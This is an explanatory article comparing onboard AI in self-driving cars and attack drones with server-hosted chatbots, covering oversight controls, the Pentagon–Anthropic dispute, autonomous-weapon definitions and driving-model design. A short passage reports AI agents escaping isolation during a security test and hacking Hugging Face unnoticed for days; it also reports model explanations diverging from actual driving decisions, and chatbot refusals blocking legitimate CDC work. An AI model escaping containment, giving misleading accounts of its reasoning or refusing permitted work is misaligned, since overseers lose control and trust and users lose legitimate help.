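# Onboard AI in self-driving cars and military drones: how it decides, how it fails and who answers for it

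## What onboard AI is

Onboard AI is artificial intelligence that runs on a computer inside the machine it steers. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis now working in several American and Chinese cities, depend on it, as do some attack drones in the war in Ukraine. Engineers usually call this "edge deployment" because the computer is at the edge of a network rather than at its centre. By contrast, the server-hosted AI that most people know from chatbots runs in a company's data centre, and users reach it over a network.

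Onboard AI runs inside the vehicle or drone itself, but developers train it the same way as AI that runs elsewhere. They use large computers to adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. They then copy the finished model into each vehicle or drone, where it can use only the processor, memory and electricity the machine carries.

### A typed question and a camera frame

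When someone types a question to a chatbot on a phone, the phone does little more than encrypt the text and send it through a mobile mast or home router to the company's data centre. Software there checks the account, adds the company's instructions and the earlier conversation, and splits everything into tokens, short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers. The model computes its answer one token at a time on specialised chips, and the server sends the pieces back as they appear. If the connection drops halfway, the user waits and tries again.

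A frame from a car's camera has a much shorter trip, because a computer in the car processes it without needing a network connection. The sensor turns light into a grid of pixel values, and a cable carries the grid to the computer. A neural network, which is a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic, locates and labels the objects in the picture, such as a parked van or a pedestrian at the kerb. Software compares the frame with earlier ones to work out the pedestrian's speed and direction. It then forecasts where she will be in the next few seconds, plans a manoeuvre, and converts the plan into a steering angle and a braking force. By the time the brakes take effect, the computer has repeated the cycle with newer frames.

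*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, calls this work the "dynamic driving task". The term covers detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, steering, changing speed and signalling, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. This division happens to match the way a robotaxi uses its connection. A booking can come from a server and arrive two seconds late without hurting anyone, but a braking command that arrived that late could injure someone.

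### Why cars and drones compute locally

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 3 metres before it starts to brake if it waits 100 milliseconds for an answer from a remote server, and 30 metres if it waits a second. A good mobile connection can often complete a round trip within 100 milliseconds, and 3 metres might be tolerable on an empty road. But the connection can also stall for a second in a crowded area, and designers have to plan for that. The server's computing time adds to the delay. Onboard computing has delays too, since the neural network needs time to process each frame. But engineers can measure those delays in advance and keep them within a limit, because the data doesn't travel over a connection shared with other users.

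Coverage is a separate problem from speed. Cars go through tunnels, underground garages and country roads with no signal. Drones lose contact as they descend towards a distant target, because the ground and the curve of the earth come between them and the operator's antenna. Radio engineers call this limit the radio horizon. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *The Fourth Law*, quotes the drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk as saying that onboard guidance for the end of the flight overcomes this limit and lets drones reach targets 50 to 90 km away and beyond. Azhnyuk sells such guidance, so the range is a manufacturer's figure, but the geometry of the radio horizon is not in doubt.

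Camera data is also hard to transmit because there is so much of it. A typed question takes up a few hundred bytes, while one uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up about 6.2 megabytes. At thirty frames a second, a single camera produces some 187 megabytes, or 1.5 gigabits, every second, and self-driving cars carry several cameras. Video compression shrinks the stream many times over, but it adds delay and discards detail, and hundreds of cars in one city would still have to share the limited capacity of the same masts.

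In war, the strongest reason for onboard AI is jamming. A jammer drowns radio signals in noise, so a drone loses contact with its operator or its satellite navigation. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test near Kyiv of a drone from The Fourth Law, one of Azhnyuk's two companies. The pilot picked out a moving car on his screen, the drone locked on, and he let go of the control stick while it flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which take about 17 seconds at 30 metres per second. During that time, the drone doesn't need the video link or the pilot's commands, the signals a jammer would attack.

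Onboard AI hardware can be very cheap. The Fourth Law's module added roughly $70 to the cost of a drone in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*.

### Driving levels, operating conditions and the safe stop

"Self-driving" covers very different divisions of labour between person and machine, which SAE International sorts into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. A level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed. A level 2 system controls both, but the driver must still watch the road and step in at once when needed. Only systems at level 3 and above count as automated driving systems, because they do all the driving while engaged. Level 3 still relies on a person who stays ready to take over on request. Within set limits, a level 4 system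 also handles its own failures, so it needs no such person. A level 5 system would drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could.

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters legally. Under a vehicle regulation published in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, assistance systems support the driver without replacing them, and only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving. Level 3 is awkward because the driver may disengage but still has to take over when alerted. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in five seconds.

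Levels 1 to 4 apply only within a system's "operational design domain", meaning the places, speeds, weather and road types its maker designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Without knowing these conditions, it is hard to judge from the level how difficult the system's task is. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers, whereas a level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. The manufacturer bases the level on what it intends the system to do, not on test results, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level.

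When a trip cannot or should not continue, a level 4 system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE International defines this as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has failed and where, the car may pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing or stop in its lane. The car may be moving at motorway speed when something fails, and the system cannot count on a server for help, so the car must carry its own backups. The standard's examples include a second computing module and a backup power source.

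Regulators have begun to build on these ideas. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, requiring them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The terms are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026) lists a change, in one table of those rules, from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker assurance.

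### Autonomous weapons and the human "loop"

For weapons, the important distinction is whether a person or the machine chooses the target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike (ICRC, 2026).

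A weapon does not need AI to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. A landmine qualifies because its sensor, rather than a soldier, sets off the explosion. A drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined. The ICRC also objects to saying that autonomous weapons make a "decision", because a human always decides to launch the attack and humans remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful.

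Military and policy discussions often use looser terms. With a human "in the loop", the weapon strikes only what a person has selected or approved. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes between activation and strike. Outlook India (2026) cautions that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that how much control people have depends on the weapon's design, its deployment and whether an operator can step in before the strike. The labels also don't specify which choice the human makes. In a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, operators reportedly chose the station and the drone's software chose the object to hit there, so a person was in the loop only for the first choice.

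### Onboard, autonomous and disconnected

People often confuse three properties of drones and driverless cars. AI is "onboard" if the model runs on the machine itself. A machine is "autonomous" if it can make the choices that matter without a person making or approving each one, and "disconnected" if it is working without a live link to people or servers. Any of these properties can be present without the others.

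| Case | Where the AI runs | Who makes the choices | Live link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | In the car | The driving system, on the road; the passenger picks the destination | Normally present |
| Remotely piloted drone | On the drone, if it has any | The pilot | Needed throughout |
| Drone with last-mile guidance | On the drone | The pilot picks the target; software steers the final stretch | Not needed after lock-on |
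| Chatbot agent | In a data centre | The model, step by step, within a task that a person set | Needed throughout |

A robotaxi drives itself but stays connected to its operator. Waymo, the largest American operator, has staff who can respond to requests from its cars at a distance, which is called remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. The car still does the driving. If the assistant had steered or braked it directly, that would have been remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. SAE International also avoids calling such cars "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a car depends on outside communication for important functions. It calls systems with that dependence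 "cooperative". The ICRC (2019) uses "autonomous" for systems that operate without human intervention by interacting with their environment, which would describe a robotaxi most of the time.

A remotely piloted drone may carry software that helps it hold its course or highlights vehicles on the pilot's screen. This software is onboard AI, but the pilot flies the drone and chooses the target, and a jammer can defeat the drone by cutting its link to the pilot. Last-mile guidance lets the drone complete its final approach without that link, but the pilot still chooses the target. Resistance to jamming is therefore poor evidence that a drone is an autonomous weapon, as Outlook India also notes.

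A chatbot agent is a chatbot with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that let it carry out a task in many steps. It may work for hours without anyone approving each step, but it depends entirely on a data centre.

Sometimes all three properties occur together. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found an onboard computer able to run AI software but no parts for communicating with an operator. The drones appeared to select targets independently. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

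Azhnyuk draws the line elsewhere, by the kind of software. He told NPR that the AI in his drones is very different from the data-centre AI behind Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and even from the AI that drives a Tesla. He called his products "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. That is a fair description of their scale, since a module costing some tens of dollars recognises a few kinds of object and steers towards one of them, but cannot hold a conversation or draw up a plan. It is still a deep neural network that learned to recognise tanks and other vehicles from hours of combat footage. One can infer little about human control from its small size, because a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon and contains no AI. Azhnyuk himself said that this kind of image recognition can be used to navigate, to fly towards a target or to choose one.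 In the drones that NPR watched, the pilot chooses the target because the company built them that way.

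## What a developer can watch and stop on its own servers, and what is lost on the device

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers handles every message its customers send, so it can log each exchange and screen what goes into the model and what comes out. It can also suspend a customer's account, replace the model for all users at once, or switch it off.

Anthropic uses several of these controls on Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the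 Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Such controls can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to get the agency a suitable model.

### The same controls on a robotaxi and a drone

How much a developer can still watch and stop when the AI runs on board depends mostly on whether the machine keeps a connection. The table compares a robotaxi that stays in contact with its operating company and an attack drone that carries no radio.

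| Control | Connected robotaxi | Drone with no radio |
|---|---|---|
| Log every exchange | Weakens: most recordings arrive after the event | Disappears, unless someone recovers the wreck |
| Screen inputs and outputs | Weakens: only checks inside the car act in time | Weakens to rules loaded before launch |
| Suspend accounts | Survives: the company can bar a passenger or withdraw a car | Disappears once the maker has sold the parts |
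| Replace the model | Survives, but takes longer | Disappears at launch |
| Shut it down | Weakens: needs a connection and a safe place to stop | Disappears at launch |

A robotaxi can record far more than a chat log contains, but its cameras produce too much data to send it all while driving. The car transmits short extracts, such as the seconds around a hard stop, and stores the rest until it is parked. Engineers can then replay a crash frame by frame and correct the software, but this doesn't help anyone the car has already hit. A drone can also keep a log, but the explosion usually destroys it, and anything that survives is left with the people it attacked. Ukrainian investigators could read the computer recovered at Zaporizhzhia only because its owners had not encrypted it. Encryption protects a maker's code from the enemy, but it also prevents investigators from finding out what the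 software was trained to hit.

A chatbot user waits briefly while a second program screens the question or the answer. A car can't wait for a server to approve each braking command, so any check has to run on the car itself. The company might install separate software that brakes whenever the planned path crosses an obstacle. This check works without a connection, but it stays the same until the next update. A drone can carry similar rules, such as a ban on striking outside a mapped area, but whoever loads the software decides whether to keep them.

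Suspending a robotaxi passenger's account prevents bookings but doesn't affect the driving. The company can stop the driving by taking the car out of service, because it keeps the car. A drone maker's supplier loses that control once it sells the parts. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Nvidia, the American chip company, does not sell its Jetson Orin minicomputers in Russia but acknowledges that they are available on resale markets. Ukrainian intelligence has found Jetson modules in Russia's V2U drone, in a variant of the Shahed attack drone and in a cruise missile. Two international export control regimes don't cover autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, restricts delivery systems by payload and range, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 member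 states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses.

Capture is also a risk because each machine contains a copy of its model. Someone who steals a robotaxi's computer or picks up an unexploded drone may be able to extract the copy, study its weaknesses or run it elsewhere. A chatbot's users receive only the model's answers.

A company replaces a hosted model by changing what runs on its servers, and every later request goes to the new version. A robotaxi company sends new software to its cars wirelessly, in an over-the-air update. Cars normally install these updates while parked, so the fleet may run different versions for a time. American regulators treat some of these updates as recalls, which are formal remedies for a safety defect, although several recalls did not end the errors they addressed. A drone with no radio can receive new software only on the ground,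 from whoever has the drone.

That limit exists because the drone has no communications link and does not return. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight, according to Hindustan Times.

Switching off a robotaxi fleet, unlike switching off a chatbot, leaves heavy objects on public roads, so a fleet-wide stop command has to tell each car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A car in a tunnel may receive the command late. Designers must also decide what a car does when it loses its connection. If it keeps driving, the developer can't stop it during an outage, but if it stops, a network failure halts the whole fleet. An outage in Wuhan showed how hazardous a halted fleet can be. The maker of a drone with no radio can only limit it by setting a timer or a boundary before launch. Adding a receiver for an abort signal would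 let the maker call the drone back, but it would also give the enemy something to jam or imitate.

### Harm in seconds and harm that leaves time

Logging activity and suspending accounts help only if someone can act before the damage is done. When a chatbot drafts a fraudulent letter, someone still has to send it and the target has to believe it. That may take hours or days, which gives a monitoring team time to find the exchange, close the account and warn the target. A car or a guided drone can hit someone before a human reviewer finishes reading an alert. Against harm that fast, the useful safeguards are the ones engineers and commanders set up beforehand: testing, onboard checks, and limits on where and when the machine may operate.

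Onboard AI can also do harm slowly. If a robotaxi fleet misreads one type of road layout, the cars will repeat the mistake in many places, usually without a crash. Each repetition leaves a recording, which gives the company time to find the pattern in its logs and correct it with an update. Server-hosted AI can do harm quickly once it has tools. An agent with access to a company's computers can delete a database in seconds, and the developer's monitoring team would see the command only afterward, in the log.

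### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in court over how much control a developer should have when its customer is an army. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the military has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

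Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, and that the guardrails such weapons need do not yet exist. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

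Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to give way. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A commander has good reason to worry about this, because a developer that can stop misuse can also stop a lawful mission.

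But Anthropic had no such switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot access Claude Gov after deployment. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene. The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore a contractual promise that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic has less control over Claude Gov, even though it runs on servers, than a robotaxi company has over its cars.

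The court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, under another law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises that ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and explains that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had said at the hearing in May that the military would need a totally different model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer that holds its own copy of a model still depends on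 the developer for the next version, and the same would be true of a model in a car or a drone.

The case remains open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Whether cloud-only deployment prevents autonomous weapons

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's deadline and presented server hosting as a safeguard. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that OpenAI's cloud deployment would not permit fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment". It also lists other protections. OpenAI runs the safety software and can update the classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. Its engineers with security clearance work with the government, and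 it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms.

The argument holds for a drone with no radio, which can't consult a model in a data centre. Because OpenAI hosts its own model, it also keeps controls that Anthropic lacks over Claude Gov. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits, but outsiders can't check that claim because the work is classified. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, reportedly called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

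The contract is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published forbids the system to direct such weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if those laws and policies later change. That term matters because in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in July repeat the ban without limiting it to cases where human control is required.

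The military also asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a document that Biddle (2026) obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

A developer can also fail to oversee a model that it hosts. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped their isolation during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the multi-day operation, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the alert that exposed the agents to several days after the break-in. Because OpenAI owned the servers, it could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but nobody noticed in time.

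A more serious weakness in the cloud-only argument is that the model choosing a target doesn't have to be inside the weapon. A hosted model could rank possible targets from satellite images and intercepted messages, then send the coordinates to a drone whose onboard software only has to steer it there. Jamming would not prevent this, because the drone needs the data centre only before launch. If nobody checked the targets, the system as a whole would meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

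Armies reportedly use software for much of this already. The magazine +972 and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for a person to approve. The Israel Defense Forces reject that description and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Amodei lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's uses of Claude, a commercial model. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support US operations in the Iran war. Neither account describes Claude choosing a target, but target lists come from intelligence analysis and planning.

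Cloud-only deployment does not block this route, so OpenAI's remaining protections have to cover it. This is hard for its classifiers because a request to rank vehicles by the threat they pose may read the same whether an officer will study the answer or a program will send it straight to a drone.

A weapon maker also doesn't need a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A drone that searches for one class of object, such as fuel tanks, needs only a small image classifier, which can run on a Jetson Orin that retails from $249. According to Hindustan Times, Russia has taken this approach. To build the classifier, a developer needs labelled pictures of the target and a computer with a good graphics card, and no AI laboratory controls the supply of either.

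## How a self-driving car decides with its own computer

A robotaxi needs much more software than a drone that hunts for fuel tanks, because it has to deal with everything that moves around it.

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 40 metres behind a delivery van, when the van's brake lights come on. The robotaxi can brake or move into the next lane, where a motorcycle is approaching from behind.

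### From the sensors to the brakes

The cameras pick up the red of the brake lights. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo from a van 40 metres away returns after about 267 billionths of a second. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and the shift in the echo's frequency also gives the van's speed relative to the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), radar keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust, which obscure the cameras. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map, which the software treats as one more input. Tesla uses neither lidar nor radar and relies mainly on video from eight cameras.

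A neural network turns these readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a size and a level of confidence. Tracking software then matches each object to the same object in earlier frames to work out how it is moving. If the van was 40.0 metres ahead and is 39.4 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, the gap is closing at 6 metres per second. But an error of 20 centimetres in either position would change the result by 2 metres per second. The software therefore combines several frames, which makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect sudden changes.

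Next, the software forecasts what other road users will do. The van might slow gently, stop or turn into a driveway, and the software assigns each possibility a probability. The forecasts depend on one another and on what the robotaxi does. For example, the motorcyclist may hold back if the van swerves. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, describes a forecasting model called MotionLM that treats these interactions like a conversation, with each small movement as a word and each path as a sentence. Its design resembles that of a large language model.

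The planner compares possible paths for the robotaxi, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic rules, comfort and progress. Here the motorcycle rules out the lane change, so the car brakes behind the van. The plan is a list of future positions. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a research model for driving whose list has 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart. The model produces an acceleration and a curvature for each step, and equations of motion convert them into positions. This keeps the path close to what a real car can follow.

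Finally, a controller converts the path into a steering angle and brake pressure. It measures how the car responds and corrects the commands, for example by braking harder on a downhill slope. The car follows only the first part of each plan before a newer one replaces it. If the van turns off the road after half a second, the robotaxi releases its brakes long before it would have stopped.

### Separate modules or one network

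Early self-driving systems gave each of these jobs its own program, or module. Waymo once had one model to recognize pedestrians, another to track cars and another to detect when a light turned green. Modules make errors easier to trace. If the car brakes late for the van, engineers can check whether the detector missed it, the tracker miscalculated its speed or the planner chose the wrong action.

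The drawback is that each module passes on only part of what it has computed. Suppose a detector rates an object on the road as 60% likely to be a plastic bag and 40% likely to be a small animal. If it passes on only the label "bag", the planner can't account for the possibility of an animal. Engineers can design the detector to pass on the probabilities as well, but they still have to decide in advance which details the next module will need.

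Tesla replaced its modules with a single "end-to-end" network, which takes in raw sensor data and produces steering and acceleration commands. In a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the head of the company's AI team used a puddle to explain why (Elluswamy, 2026). A car might have one rule to avoid puddles and another to stay out of the oncoming lane, but which rule should give way depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see. Elluswamy also showed a Tesla waiting for a line of chickens to cross the road. He argued that a modular system would need something like a chicken-leg detector to do the same, while an end-to-end network can learn the behaviour from examples.

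A network that learns to drive from examples takes in so much input that it can pick up on coincidences. By Elluswamy's rough count, 30 seconds of video and other inputs come to about two billion tokens, which the network must reduce to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. In a second talk of the same title in June, he gave the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

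Waymo objects that engineers can't easily tell how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president for onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He points out that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, or produce confident errors, and that a car on the road can't reload and try again. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. Waymo's post includes no test results for the end-to-end systems it rejected, and Elluswamy's examples of puddles and chickens are clips that Tesla chose to show, so neither company's evidence settles the dispute.

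The two designs are also more alike than this argument suggests, as Understanding AI contends in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. A fast part combines the camera, lidar and radar data. A slower one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that forecasts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Engineers train these parts together, as in end-to-end training, so an error in the final path can lead to corrections as far back as the sensor processing. But Waymo's model also produces an explicit description of the objects and the road that other software on the car can inspect.

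Tesla's network can also produce such descriptions. Elluswamy said that engineers can have it output vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries to find out why it made a mistake. In February he said that they can attach these outputs during training and detach them on the road. In Waymo's design, separate software uses the description to check the path while the car is driving.

The reason a network gives in readable output may not be the real reason it drove as it did. *Alpamayo-R1* describes an Nvidia model that writes a short explanation before it produces a path, and measures how well the two match. An early version scored 0.62 out of 1. When Nvidia trained the model only to write better explanations, their quality rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match with the path fell to 0.53. Rewarding the match as well raised it to 0.85. An engineer who read such an explanation after a crash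 could still be misled about the cause.

### Fitting a large model into a car

According to Vanhoucke's slides, driving performance improves with the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing done at run time. But a car has limited electricity and cooling, and its computer has to finish each plan before the scene has changed too much.

Developers therefore train a large "teacher" model in a data centre and use it to train a smaller "student" for the car, a method called distillation. They run the teacher on recorded drives and adjust the student until its outputs resemble the teacher's. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* notes that the student can also learn to match the teacher's features, the patterns of numbers inside the network. The teacher's output can contain more information than the recording.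 For a recording in which the van stopped, the teacher might assign 70% to a stop, 25% to a gentle slowdown and 5% to a turn, and the student learns from all three figures.

Waymo's teacher models are too big to run in its vehicles. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which other companies can adapt, are also meant as teacher models. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the later Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion. Nvidia's *LLM Info* explains that developers can distil these models into compact ones for DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's computer for cars.

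Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the load further. Ten billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 10 gigabytes at 8 bits and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Fewer bits also mean coarser rounding, since 8 bits can represent 256 different values and 4 bits only 16. Nvidia rates the Thor computer at about 1,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and twice that with 4-bit numbers. These peak rates don't show how long a particular model takes to plan a path.

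Two sets of measurements give a better idea. *Alpamayo-R1* reports times on a powerful workstation graphics card. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports times for the publicly released model on the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer.

| Output | Hardware | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, no written reasoning | Workstation card | 29 ms | 0.6 m |
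| One path with written reasoning | Workstation card | 99 ms | 2 m |
| The same, with the path generated token by token | Workstation card | 312 ms | 6 m |
| One path with written reasoning | DGX Spark | about 4 s | 80 m |
| Six paths, each with its own reasoning | DGX Spark | 13.3 s | 267 m |
| Six paths with shared reasoning, after optimisation | DGX Spark | 4.1 s | 82 m |

Nvidia gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, and its model takes 99, of which it spends 70 generating 40 tokens of reasoning. The DGX Spark produced about ten tokens a second, so a single token took roughly as long as the Nvidia model's entire cycle. Jeon and colleagues judged 4 seconds impractical for real-time use. The two results don't contradict each other, since the hardware and test set-ups differed, but neither comes from a computer installed in a production car.

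Jeon and colleagues point out that a slow reasoning model can still be useful alongside a fast one. Waymo pairs the two because it finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the fast part may find a clear lane past it, while the slow part can signal that the car should turn around. Tesla tries to get the benefit of reasoning without the delay. According to Elluswamy, the car doesn't have time to generate so many reasoning tokens, but engineers can distil much of the reasoning into the network during training.

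Compression probably reduces a model's performance most in unusual situations. Waymo says that distillation retains the superior performance of the large models, but doesn't publish the difference between teacher and student. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* offers some indirect evidence. In its experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters predicted paths with 11% less error than one with half a billion. Written reasoning cut the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and by 12% in difficult ones, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. A car that has to do without the reasoning therefore loses the most accuracy in difficult scenes. However, none of these models was distilled from another, and a well-distilled small model might do better than one trained without a teacher.

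Those errors also look smaller than they would on the road, because Nvidia let the model propose six paths and counted only the one closest to the human driver's. A real car has to follow one path. In a separate test that used the model's most likely path, the error was about 2 metres.

An average can also hide a failure on a rare case. If a burning vehicle appears in one of 100,000 training clips, a student that gets only that clip wrong still matches its teacher almost perfectly on average. Rounding can cause similar failures, because an error too small to matter in most scenes may change a close decision. Developers try to compensate by adding more rare scenes to the training data. Tesla searches its customers' driving for them, and Waymo also creates them in simulation. This helps with the dangers the developers have found or imagined.

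### Checking the planned path

Since a trained network can produce a dangerous path without any warning, Waymo runs a separate validation layer on the car, which it calls a hard backstop. The layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. But the layer itself uses AI techniques, and Waymo doesn't set out the layer's rules as formulas in either of its posts.

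Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has published a check in full. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five rules of careful driving into mathematics:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way.
- Take care where visibility is poor.
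- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Engineers can apply RSS to any planner, including a neural network that nobody fully understands, because it looks only at how the car moves.

For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the rear car's front and the front car's back | To be calculated |
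| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Least braking the rear car applies after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

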